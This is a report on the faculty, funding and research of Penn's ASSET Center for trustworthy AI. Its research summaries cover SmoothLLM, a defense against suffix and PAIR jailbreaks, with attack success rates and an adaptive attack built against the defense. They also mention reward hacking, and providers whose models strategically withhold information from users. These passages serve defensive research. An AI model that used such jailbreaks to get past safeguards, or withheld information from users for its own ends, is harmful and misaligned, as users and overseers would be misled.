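# The Faculty and Research Groups of Penn's ASSET Center for Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy AI

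## Who belongs to the center, and in which departments

The ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) is a research center in the University of Pennsylvania's School of Engineering and Applied Science (Penn Engineering). Rajeev Alur has directed it since it opened in the summer of 2022. He is a computer scientist who works in formal methods, the use of logic and proof to check that a system behaves as its designers intend. Professors who join keep their own departments, laboratories and students. The center connects them mainly through seed grants, doctoral fellowships, a weekly seminar and joint bids for larger awards.

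ASSET started as part of the Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS) Initiative, a wider Penn Engineering program in data science. *About ASSET* describes the school's plan to connect the groups in machine learning, programming languages, natural language processing, robotics and human-computer interaction, then bring in the rest of the university, starting with medicine. By late 2023 the center had over 40 faculty and 50 students.

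### What the center means by its three adjectives

Under the founding statement, a safe system must make correct decisions (a self-driving car stops at a red light), respond sensibly when it lacks information, and detect its own mistakes. Explainability is a response to the opacity of learned systems. People don't write the rules that a trained model follows, so they can't read the code to find out why the model gave one answer and not another. Alur treats only trustworthiness as relative, because it "depends on the person who needs to trust it". A patient whose device delivers medication autonomously may care most about safety, while a clinician looking at an AI diagnosis may want the reasons.

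Alur's more recent statement of the problem came out of a workshop that the center hosted on February 26, 2025. The US National Science Foundation had been running a grant program on safe learning-enabled systems with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and Alur brought its grantees together with machine learning theorists and language researchers. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), starts from the observation that current models come with no safety guarantees on their predictions and occasionally make mistakes on even simple problems. Designers have traditionally aimed for accuracy. The participants wanted safety to be a first-class design goal too, but they found no single definition of it.

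The participants sorted the definitions of safety in use by where the danger comes from. It may come from the state of the system itself, in which case an engineer can often write a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the system must and must not do, such as that a car never exceeds the speed limit or that a quadrotor never hits the ceiling. It may come from an adversary, such as someone using a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. It may also come from the interaction between the system and the people around it. The participants were fairly demanding about this third kind, holding that a model that reaches the correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. In all three cases, safety also depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the house of a person who needs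 assistance.

Guarantees also vary in strength. Formal verification can establish that a system behaves safely even in the worst case, but it scales badly and needs assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and easily fail under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. Testing offers no formal guarantee, though the participants still thought it crucial. Some also worried that designers who guard against exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it is less safe.

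The report also contains an argument that academics with government grants should take on this work, because safety is hard to monetize and industry therefore gives it lower priority.

### Amazon's money and the fellowships

A large AI company pays for ASSET's doctoral fellowships, which is in slight tension with that argument. Fischler (2023), in *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students*, reported the first gift in May 2023, $700,000 for ten students from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Melissa Pappas (2024), a writer for Penn Engineering, reported in *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI* that a second $700,000 followed in April 2024 for another ten students. (George Pappas, who appears often below, is a professor of electrical engineering.) The ASSET Center announced $840,000 for twelve students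 for 2025, and Melissa Pappas (2026), in *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows*, gave the same figures for the latest cohort. Over four years, the gifts total $3.08 million for 44 students, with every cohort funded at $70,000 a student.

The center chooses the AWS ASSET Fellows, who are doctoral students supported by Amazon's gift. Amazon has some say in the selection. In 2024, Penn faculty nominated students and a center committee selected the ten fellows "with input from the AWS team". According to Alur, interest from AWS's Automated Reasoning group led to two extra places in 2025. Those places focused specifically on logical reasoning and AI, so the sponsor's interests shaped the subject of at least some of the research.

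Two of the advisers, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who work on the theory of fairness and learning, were Amazon Scholars (academics who also work for the company) when the 2023 and 2024 gifts arrived. Their students took two of the ten places in each of those years. Across all four cohorts, six of the 44 fellows were advised by Kearns, Roth or both. The announcements do not name the committee's members, so it is unclear whether either professor had a vote. The 2026 announcement lists only their Penn chairs, so they may or may not still hold the Amazon posts.

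AWS's involvement goes beyond funding. The center scheduled a day-long *AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium* for September 11, 2026, with a keynote by Byron Cook, a vice president at AWS. The center planned for industry ties from early on. Staff at the university's commercialization office worked with Alur on a program for corporate affiliates, according to the Penn Center for Innovation's *New ASSET Center*.

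### How to tell who is a member

Membership in a center like this is looser than a faculty post. The ASSET Center's *People* page lists an executive committee, a larger group of faculty, and students and postdocs, some of whom have since left. It gives research themes beside most names. Most of the faculty are from Computer and Information Science (CIS), and many of the rest are from Electrical and Systems Engineering (ESE). The center also has members from mechanical engineering, radiology, biostatistics and the statistics department at Wharton, Penn's business school.

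Strictly, an ASSET affiliate is a professor named as belonging to the center on its own pages or the professor's. Alur is the director, and Chris Callison-Burch, who works on natural language processing, sits on the executive committee. Osbert Bastani says on his homepage that he is a member. The center calls Eric Wong "ASSET Faculty", and its 2023 profile presents Surbhi Goel's research as part of the center's effort. Melissa Pappas, writing for the school rather than the center, described all eleven advisers of the 2024 fellows as "working in the ASSET Center", and this report counts them as affiliates on that basis. They are Alur, Wong, Kearns, Aaron Roth, René Vidal, Danaé Metaxa and five professors with shorter entries further down.

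Insup Lee, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani, Mayur Naik and Mark Yatskar probably belong to the center, though this is an inference. Each has advised at least two fellows, which suggests affiliation but does not prove it. The center's *ASSET Alumni* page also lists a former postdoc of Lee's. George Pappas, Hassani and Yatskar all received seed grants from a program that *Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants* (Melissa Pappas, 2024) describes as a collaboration between ASSET researchers and the medical school. Naik holds a large medical award jointly with Alur.

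Dan Roth, a Penn specialist in language and machine reasoning, works on the center's questions, but a formal affiliation is unconfirmed. Roth took part in the 2025 workshop as a Penn researcher but advised none of the 44 fellows, and the biography on Penn Engineering's *Dan Roth* page doesn't mention ASSET. Roth is also Chief AI Scientist at Oracle, according to that biography and Oracle's own *Dan Roth* page, and was a vice president at AWS AI until June 2024. The first two Amazon gifts came during Roth's time at AWS, though neither announcement mentions Roth having any part in them. Roth's Cognitive Computation Group at Penn has continued to take research interns.

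The four fellowship lists include 30 different advisers, or 28 excluding 2023. By primary department, 23 of the 30 are in CIS, five are in ESE, one is in bioengineering and neuroscience, and one is at Wharton. The center counted over 40 faculty in 2023, so more than ten members must never have advised a fellow. The lists especially undercount people in medicine.

### The main research groups

Titles change quickly; Bastani, for example, was an assistant professor in the 2025 fellowship announcement and is now an associate professor. Most of the posts and specialties here come from Penn Engineering's *Our Faculty*, and later changes come from the school's *Faculty Directory*. "Own group" means that those listings don't name a separate laboratory for the professor.

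| Name | Current title | Department | Group or laboratory | Specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeev Alur | Zisman Family Professor; founding director of ASSET | CIS | ASSET Center | Formal methods, cyber-physical systems, programming languages |
| Insup Lee | Cecilia Fitler Moore Professor | CIS, ESE | PRECISE Center (director) | Embedded and real-time systems, medical devices |
| George Pappas | UPS Foundation Professor of Transportation; Associate Dean for Research | ESE, CIS, Mechanical Engineering | Own group | Safe autonomy, formal methods |
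| Osbert Bastani | Associate Professor | CIS | trustml@Penn | Program synthesis, machine learning, formal methods |
| Eric Wong | Assistant Professor | CIS | Own group | Safe and trustworthy AI, debugging of learned systems |
| Hamed Hassani | Associate Professor | ESE, CIS | Own group | Robust machine learning, optimization |
| Mayur Naik | Misra Family Professor | CIS | Own group | Program analysis, machine learning |
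| Surbhi Goel | Magerman Term Assistant Professor | CIS | Own group | Learning theory |
| Dan Roth (affiliation unconfirmed) | Eduardo D. Glandt Distinguished Professor; Chief AI Scientist, Oracle | CIS | Cognitive Computation Group | Natural language processing, reasoning |
| Aaron Roth | Henry Salvatori Professor of Computer & Cognitive Science | CIS | Own group | Algorithmic fairness, differential privacy |
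| Michael Kearns | National Center Professor of Management & Technology | CIS | Warren Center (founding director) | Machine learning, algorithmic game theory |
| René Vidal | Rachleff University Professor | ESE, Radiology, CIS | IDEAS (director) | Computer vision, biomedical imaging |
| Danaé Metaxa | Raj and Neera Singh Term Assistant Professor | CIS, Annenberg School for Communication | Own group | Fairness, human-computer interaction |
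| Chris Callison-Burch | Raj and Neera Singh Professor | CIS | Own group | Natural language processing, crowdsourcing |
| Mark Yatskar | Assistant Professor | CIS | Own group | Language, vision, fairness in AI |

The table gives Dan Roth the title that he and Oracle both use. The school's directory doesn't list his chair, so the current terms of his Penn appointment are less certain than his Oracle post. Alur also advises the School of Advanced Computing at Ashoka University, according to the university's *Rajeev Alur*. Goel holds an AI2050 fellowship from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences to study why modern AI systems succeed and fail, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn assistant professor named AI early career fellow* (2025).

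The next group mixes confirmed affiliates with professors whose only documented tie is a fellow. The last column separates them.

| Name | Current title and department | Specialty, or the fellow's subject | Tie to ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle Ungar | Professor, CIS | Language and mental health | Named in 2024 |
| Sharath Chandra Guntuku | Research Associate Professor, CIS | Conversational agents | Named in 2024 |
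| Jacob Gardner | Assistant Professor, CIS | AI for health, statistical inference | Named in 2024 |
| Kostas Daniilidis | Ruth Yalom Stone Professor, CIS | 3D and 4D vision | Named in 2024 |
| Pratik Chaudhari | Associate Professor, ESE and CIS | Deep learning, robotics | Named in 2024 |
| Dinesh Jayaraman | Associate Professor, CIS and ESE | Vision and robotics | Adviser, 2023 and 2025 |
| Steve Zdancewic | Schlein Family President's Distinguished Professor, CIS | Programming languages for neural networks | Adviser, 2023 and 2025 |
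| Sampath Kannan | Henry Salvatori Professor, CIS | Fair algorithms | Adviser, 2023 |
| Anindya De | Associate Professor, CIS | Fair algorithms | Adviser, 2023 |
| Nikolai Matni | Associate Professor, ESE and CIS | Learning for safety-critical control | Adviser, 2025 |
| Erik Waingarten | Assistant Professor, CIS | Algorithms for massive datasets | Adviser, 2025 |
| Konrad Kording | Nathan Francis Mossell University Professor, Bioengineering, Neuroscience and CIS | Programming languages for neural networks | Adviser, 2025 |
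| Zachary Ives | Adani President's Distinguished Professor and chair, CIS | Data integration and provenance | Adviser, 2026 |
| Ryan Marcus | Assistant Professor, CIS | Language models in database queries | Adviser, 2026 |
| Jiatao Gu | Assistant Professor, CIS | Multimodal AI agents | Adviser, 2026 |
| Enric Boix-Adsera | Assistant Professor, Statistics and Data Science, Wharton | Distilling large models into small ones | Adviser, 2026 |

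### What the groups study

The most common theme on the center's People page is machine learning with guarantees of fairness, privacy, robustness or safety, and much of this work is about how far to rely on a single prediction. Georgy Noarov, a fellow in the first cohort under Kearns and Aaron Roth, studied strong versions of two standard tools, calibration and conformal prediction. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70%, such as rain on a particular day, happen about 70% of the time. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A conformal weather forecast would list possible weather conditions instead of giving one probability of rain, and the list would typically be longer on days that are hard to predict.

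Alur and Naik share an interest in neurosymbolic learning, which combines a neural network with an ordinary program or logical rules. For example, a network might read two handwritten digits and a program might add them. In Penn Engineering's *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2025), the two professors argue that the industry's usual remedy for model errors, more data and a bigger model, guarantees neither reliability nor interpretability. Alur's students also work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, with the aim of keeping robots safe over long tasks.

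Feature attribution, a common starting point for explaining AI systems, scores how much each part of the input affected the output. Weiqiu You, a 2024 fellow in Wong's group, works on scoring groups of features instead of single ones, for users such as surgeons and cosmologists. Metaxa's lab studies systems from the outside through AI audits, in which researchers record how a system treats chosen inputs or users. *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026) profiled the lab and Metaxa's book, *Auditing AI*.

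### Neighboring centers

Several of these people run or belong to other centers with overlapping interests, so outsiders can easily credit ASSET with another center's work. Penn Computer and Information Science's *Centers + Institutes* page describes what each center covers. PRECISE, which Lee directs, studies cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and control physical equipment, from medical devices to robots. The Warren Center, with Kearns as director and Rakesh Vohra as co-director, uses economics, sociology and computing to study how data, networks and society interact. GRASP is the robotics laboratory and by far the oldest of these centers, dating from 1979. IDEAS, led by Vidal, is the broad data-science program in which ASSET began. It covers neuroscience and scientific discovery as well as trustworthy autonomous systems.

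Bastani belongs to ASSET, PRECISE and a machine learning center called PRiML. A paper from Bastani's group could be the work of any of these centers or of the group alone, so crediting the professor is more reliable than crediting a center.

### Medicine and Wharton

The center turned first to medicine. It set up seed grants of $100,000 a year with the Perelman School of Medicine and the Penn Institute for Biomedical Informatics. According to the ASSET Center, a joint committee picked seven projects from 18 applications in the first round. Six more projects followed in June 2024. Most projects pair a clinician or medical researcher with an engineer. The departments listed below are the ones they belonged to at the time of the award.

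| Medical faculty | Department | Engineering or Wharton partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi Parikh | Medical Ethics and Health Policy; Medicine | Mayur Naik | Adverse events in cancer patients |
| Elizabeth Foglia | Pediatrics | Dani Bassett | Newborn resuscitation |
| Despina Kontos | Radiology | Lyle Ungar | Breast cancer risk |
| Joan O'Brien | Ophthalmology | Osbert Bastani | Glaucoma diagnosis |
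| Spyridon Bakas, MacLean Nasrallah | Pathology and Laboratory Medicine | Sharath Chandra Guntuku | Brain tumor prognosis |
| Ian Barnett | Biostatistics | Edgar Dobriban (Wharton), Pratik Chaudhari | Psychiatric events, from phone data |
| Walter Witschey, Nadav Schwartz | Radiology; Obstetrics and Gynecology | Paris Perdikaris | Hypertension in pregnancy |
| Flavia Vitale | Neurology | Nadia Figueroa, Ruzena Bajcsy | Muscle signals for assistive robots |
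| Daniel Herman | Pathology and Laboratory Medicine | Hamed Hassani, George Pappas | Ordering of laboratory tests |
| Kevin B. Johnson, Kyra O'Brien | Biostatistics, Epidemiology and Informatics; Neurology | Eric Eaton | Frailty, from video of consultations |
| James Gee | Radiology | Mark Yatskar | Radiograph interpretation |
| Daniel Hashimoto | Surgery | Eric Wong | Surgical assistants |
| Lama Al-Aswad | Ophthalmology | Mingmin Zhao, Oleg Sokolsky | Graves' disease, from phone scans |

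A grant makes someone a partner of the center, which is a weaker tie than membership. Dobriban has a stronger claim to membership than most partners, since the center also published a news item, *Edgar Dobriban Named 2023 Sloan Research Fellow*. Chamith S. Rajapakse is clearly an affiliate, because the People page lists Rajapakse among the faculty, under trusted AI for healthcare.

The largest medical project is a four-year, $7 million award from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government funder. Alur leads the project, which aims to predict how patients with breast cancer, heart attacks or sepsis will respond to treatment, with explanations that clinicians can trust. The ASSET Center's *AI Meets Medicine* names Naik and Wong as co-investigators from engineering. The co-investigators from Penn's medical school are Qi Long, who directs its Center for Cancer Data Science;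 the cardiologists Rajat Deo and Sameed Khatana; the cancer specialist Payal Shah; and Gary Weissman from critical care.

Parikh is also a co-investigator, but left Penn after the first seed grants and is now at Emory University. Kontos has also left Penn and now holds a chair in radiological sciences at Columbia.

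## Mathematical proofs about learning systems

Several of the center's groups prove theorems about learning systems. These theorems can cover cases that nobody has tested, but their assumptions can fail in a deployed system without anyone noticing.

### Reinforcement learning from formal specifications

Choosing rewards for reinforcement learning is hard when the task is long, and a poor choice can lead to reward hacking, where the system collects rewards without doing the task. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur, 2021) presents DIRL, an algorithm that starts from a formal specification instead.

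Jothimurugan and colleagues' specification language has four constructions: achieve a condition, keep another condition true throughout, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. "Reach A, then B, avoiding C" becomes a graph with three points, for the start, A and B. One arrow runs from the start to A and another from A to B, and each carries the rule that the robot must not touch C. Allowing D as an alternative to A adds a fourth point and two more arrows. They proved that a robot's path satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some route through the graph to an end point and obeys the rule on each arrow it takes.

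DIRL trains a separate policy (a small neural network that picks the robot's actions) for each arrow it needs. The graph can't show which arrows are hard to follow, since that depends on the building, so DIRL estimates each policy's success rate from trial runs. It then looks for the route with the highest product of success rates. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can do this if each arrow's length is −log(success rate), because adding those lengths is equivalent to multiplying the rates.

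Suppose the first policies reach A 90% of the time and D 95% of the time. DIRL extends the more reliable leg first by training a policy from D to B. That policy succeeds only 50% of the time, so the whole route succeeds 47.5% of the time. The search then returns to A and trains a policy from there to B, which succeeds 80% of the time. The route through A therefore succeeds 72% of the time, and DIRL selects it. Training in this order also reduces distribution shift, because the policy from A to B is trained from the positions where the first policy leaves the robot.

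The theorem about the finished policy guarantees only that its chance of satisfying the specification is at least the product of the success rates along its route, or 72% here. The chance could be higher, since the robot may happen to succeed by another permitted route. There is no proof that DIRL finds the best route. Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal when lengths are fixed, but here the length of an arrow depends on how the robot reached it, so the search is only a heuristic. The success rates are also estimates from a simulator, and DIRL must be able to restart the robot from any state it has visited, which is easy in software but awkward with a real arm.

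In simulated tests, DIRL's training time grew roughly in line with the size of the graph. On five increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building, none of the competing methods got past the second.

The same four researchers also proved, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), that no learning algorithm can offer a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for safety specifications, such as "never enter the unsafe region". A PAC guarantee caps, with high probability, how many times an algorithm outputs a policy that is far from the best one. The cap may depend on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

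The proof uses two worlds that differ only in which of two spots is dangerous. In both, the robot can stay where it is or move to the second spot and stay there. The dangerous spot has a tiny chance of disaster at each step. If that chance is one in a million, a learner that takes 10,000 steps has about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case it can't tell the worlds apart. But if the robot stays in the dangerous spot forever, disaster is certain. The same problem arises for any fixed limit on learning steps, because the chance of disaster could be small enough that the learner would probably miss it.

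Turning the specification into rewards doesn't avoid this problem. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Alur and colleagues showed that a discounted score can rank a policy that reaches its goal quickly but sometimes fails above one that is slow but always succeeds. Their impossibility result extends to goals of the form "eventually reach A", the simplest goal a DIRL user can specify. At about the same time, other researchers proved that it covers every goal in linear temporal logic, a standard specification language, for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal was met.

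The theorem applies only when runs have unlimited length and nothing is known about the transition probabilities. A deployed robot may still get a guarantee if it works for a known number of steps or if its designers can rule out very rare transitions.

### Conformal prediction for cautious decisions

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any model, however inaccurate. For example, a hospital might have a model that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, along with records of 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training. For each patient, the hospital computes an error score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the target is for prediction sets to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new patient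 contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

The threshold is the 90th score because the new patient brings the total to 100. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold. The model doesn't have to be accurate, though a bad model will produce long, unhelpful lists. But a new scanner or a different mix of patients can break exchangeability, and then the 90% figure is no longer proven.

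This leaves open what a doctor should do with a list of diagnoses. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas, Aaron Roth and Hassani (2025) asked what kind of decision-maker should want such a set. Someone who wants the best result on average is better served by calibrated probabilities, and should act as if they were correct. Sets suit someone who wants a guarantee that, with 90% probability, the outcome will be at least a certain level of good. The aim is then to make that guaranteed minimum as high as possible on average.

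Suppose the model gives bronchitis 70%, pneumonia 25% and asthma 5%, so the set contains bronchitis and pneumonia. On a ten-point scale, rest scores 10 for bronchitis and 1 for pneumonia, while antibiotics score 6 and 8. Both treatments score the same for asthma. Rest has the higher average score when weighted by probability. A cautious doctor compares the worst cases within the set, 1 for rest and 6 for antibiotics, and prescribes antibiotics.

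Kiyani and colleagues proved that this max-min rule is the best one for someone who knows only the set and its coverage rate, when rules are judged on the least favorable population consistent with that rate. They also proved that even a cautious decision-maker who knew all the true probabilities would lose nothing by relying on a set designed for the decision at hand.

However, the best design is uncomfortable because it deliberately gives less coverage to the patients who would lose the most from caution. Average coverage stays at 90%, but an individual patient's coverage may be much lower. The practical algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, keeps the average guarantee however poor the model is, again assuming exchangeability. A better model raises the guaranteed minimum score. The proofs do not establish whether the scores of 1, 6, 8 and 10 were right.

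This work also connects to Kearns and Aaron Roth's research on fairness, because a guarantee that holds on average can fail for a particular group. When one group makes up nine-tenths of the patients, a method that covers 94% of that group and only 54% of everyone else meets a 90% target exactly. Calibration has the same weakness. A forecast of 70% can be right overall while the event happens 80% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another of equal size. The natural remedy is to require the guarantee within each group, and Kiyani and colleagues say their theory extends to this case. This is harder when groups overlap, because a forecast can be right for women and for older patients but wrong for older women. Kearns, Roth and two coauthors named this problem fairness gerrymandering. Guarantees within groups also apply only to the groups that someone has specified.

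### Alignment through competition

DIRL and conformal prediction both assume that the system's designer is trying to help the user. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues, including Aaron Roth, dropped that assumption and asked whether a user could do well in a market where every AI provider's goals differ from the user's.

In the simplest version of their model, each provider releases a fixed AI model. The user tries them all, picks the most helpful one and acts on its advice. Providers care about what the user does, whether or not the user picked their model. The key condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's goals. If Uᵢ is provider i's score for an outcome and u is the user's, then for some constant c, w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c must be within ε of u for every action and state of the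 world.

Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B each offer a model. Each company's score is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug and minus 0.2 otherwise.

| Drug prescribed | Benefit to patient | Provider A's score | Provider B's score | Average of A and B |
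|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C (its maker offers no model) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only drugs A and B on the market, the average of the two providers' scores matches the doctor's goals exactly, because their biases cancel. Adding drug C breaks the condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. C is the best of the three, but both providers lose when the doctor prescribes it, and every weighted average of their scores ranks A or B above it.

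When the condition holds, every equilibrium (a situation in which no provider gains by changing its own model alone) gives the user within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide. Suppose the doctor were doing worse than that. Either provider could then win the doctor over by releasing the perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium neither wants to, so both must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Because the doctor's goals are an average of theirs, the doctor must also like the present outcome about as much as the aligned one, which contradicts the assumption.

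Diverse advice isn't enough if the advisers don't compete. In another example, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor wants convictions and a defense attorney wants acquittals, and their scores add up to the judge's. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defense attorney reveals only part of the truth. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, which is no better than convicting everyone.

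To test how plausible the condition is in practice, Collina and colleagues made 100 artificial providers by rewording a prompt to one language model. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single provider on moral judgments, and about 75% less on film ratings. Rewordings of one prompt do not represent rival companies well, but a repeat with six quite different personas and a test on opinion polls with nine language models gave results in the same direction. The tests also do not check the theorem's condition directly, because they measured average squared error and the condition limits the largest error.

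The behavioral assumptions look harder to satisfy. Users must draw correct conclusions from what they hear and use each model as well as possible. Providers must reach an equilibrium that may be computationally hard to find. They also move only once, so the analysis leaves out repeated dealings in which they might learn to collude.

The first paper's model had one user. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended it to many users who want different things, and found that the outcome depends heavily on whether a provider can treat them differently. If it can, and if its goals split into a separate part for each user, then competition leaves each user about as well off as a perfectly aligned provider would if it had only the information all the providers share.

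This can fail completely if every user gets the same model, as with open-weight models that anyone can download. Suppose each of two providers would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other user uninformed. With a shared model, a provider can only inform both users or neither, so both providers stay silent.

Adding even one user can lower an existing user's score. In an example with a single provider, the first user scores 1 for a correct choice and 2/3 for playing safe. The provider also prefers the correct choice, so it reveals everything it knows. Then a second user joins, and the provider wants that user to play safe. Once the second user counts for half of the provider's goals, the provider scores 2/3 by staying silent and only 1/4 by disclosing everything, so it stays silent and the first user's score drops from 1 to 2/3. Collina and colleagues proved that with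 personalized models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

Taken literally, this favors chatbots that remember their users over open-weight ones. That conclusion requires real competition, because a lone provider that can tailor its answers can exploit each user separately. The shared model also works under a stronger condition, which requires that each provider's goals be a mix of its users' goals and that full disclosure be possible. On polling data, the stronger condition fit about 40% worse than the weaker one.

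### Goel's earlier theorem on transformers

Goel's earlier work was about what happens inside a network. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a small memory at each step. A light switch, for example, remembers whether it is on or off, and each press flips it. Its state after 1,000 presses can be found by following each press in order, or more quickly by counting them and checking whether the total is odd. Goel and coauthors proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can very often take similar shortcuts, replacing a long sequence of steps with a few layers working in parallel. For some machines, the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input. In their experiments, transformers found such shortcuts through ordinary training.

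The theorem is about what a transformer can represent. It doesn't guarantee that a trained network has found a correct shortcut, or one that still works on inputs unlike those in training. It also dates from a period when researchers mostly studied what a network could do in a single pass. Current models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so one pass no longer has to do the whole computation.

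Some of Goel's later theoretical work concerns whether users can rely on a model's reports. Goel, Aaron Roth and others extended a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on conversations in which two parties take turns stating their honest estimates. In the version that Collina and colleagues use in the 2025 paper, a person and a model each estimate how good every available action would be, and their estimates are guaranteed to converge. For three actions, agreement to within 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the upper bound is 9,000 rounds, too many to be practical. The two can also agree on wrong estimates, unless their information overlaps enough that having one party's information makes the other's less valuable.

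## Controlled experiments on models and their explanations

Unlike the theorems above, experiments cover only the models and data tested, but they can show that an assumption fails. Most of the models below are several generations old, so the comparisons between methods are probably still more reliable than the scores.

### Voting against jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently random characters to a harmful request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that altering 10% of such a string's characters usually stops it from working. They built a defense on that weakness with Hassani and George Pappas.

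SmoothLLM makes several copies of the request and changes random characters throughout each one, because it is unknown whether the request contains an added string or where it would be. The model answers every copy, a separate judge labels each response harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the responses with the majority label.

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of surviving in any one copy. To win a majority vote among 11 independently altered copies, it must survive in at least six, which happens about 1.2% of the time. But voting helps the attacker once the survival rate passes one half. An attack that survives in 60% of copies wins the vote about 75% of the time.

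The main test used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and a standard set of harmful requests. With no defense, the attack worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With eight or more copies and randomly replaced characters, it worked less than 1% of the time on either. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna to 13.9%.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that relies on the meaning of the request instead of odd characters. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, presumably because a meaningful sentence keeps its meaning despite a few typos. That was still better than the other defenses in the comparison. Robey and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the original. But they had to optimize it against a stand-in because the standard search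 doesn't work on SmoothLLM directly, so a better-designed attack might have been stronger.

Ten copies require ten calls to the model instead of one, though an attacker still needs far more, about 256,000 for one string. Answers also get worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

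Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoids this loss on a test of instruction following and is about as robust. It answers the unaltered request whenever the vote is harmless. This is puzzling as described, because an attacked request usually gets a harmless vote too, and answering it unaltered would then produce the harmful response.

They also suggested rewording requests instead of scrambling them. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presents such a defense, which balanced robustness and answer quality better than the other defenses tested in the paper.

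### Feature attributions: expert features and stability

A feature attribution for a photograph usually scores pixels or small patches, while a surgeon thinks in terms of organs. Wong's group worked with Lyle Ungar, the surgeon Daniel Hashimoto and Penn physicists to measure this difference. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) assembles six datasets to test whether automatic methods group raw features as an expert would.

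For the surgery images, surgeons outlined the liver, the gallbladder and a nearby landmark. The score for a group of pixels is the area it shares with the best-matching outline, divided by the total area the two cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third. A pixel's score is the average for the groups that contain it, or zero if there are none, and the image's score is the average over all its pixels. Four of the datasets have no outlines, so the researchers and domain experts wrote scoring formulas for them, such as one that gives a higher score to groups containing only dense or only empty regions of a cosmic map.

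| Data | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 |
| Maps of cosmic matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 |
| Politeness in four languages | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each dataset has its own scoring rule.

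On the surgery images, no method beat treating the whole picture as one group. Under the scoring formula, that group's score is the share of the picture that the largest outline fills, which must be about 46% on average here. A surgeon would learn nothing from such an explanation, so an explanation can score fairly high on this dataset without being useful. On the cosmic maps, random groups do almost as well as the best method. The supernova data separates the methods much better.

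FIX also relies less on experts than its name suggests for chest X-rays, where another model produced the organ outlines. It grades only how features are grouped, not whether the model used those features or whether seeing them helps experts make better decisions.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Wong's group and Goel, deals more closely with whether an explanation reflects the model. In one of its examples, an explanation picks out the patches of a photograph that supposedly led a model to answer "loggerhead sea turtle". The model gives the same answer when given only those patches, but adding three more patches from the same photograph changes the answer to "coral reef", so the explanation is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

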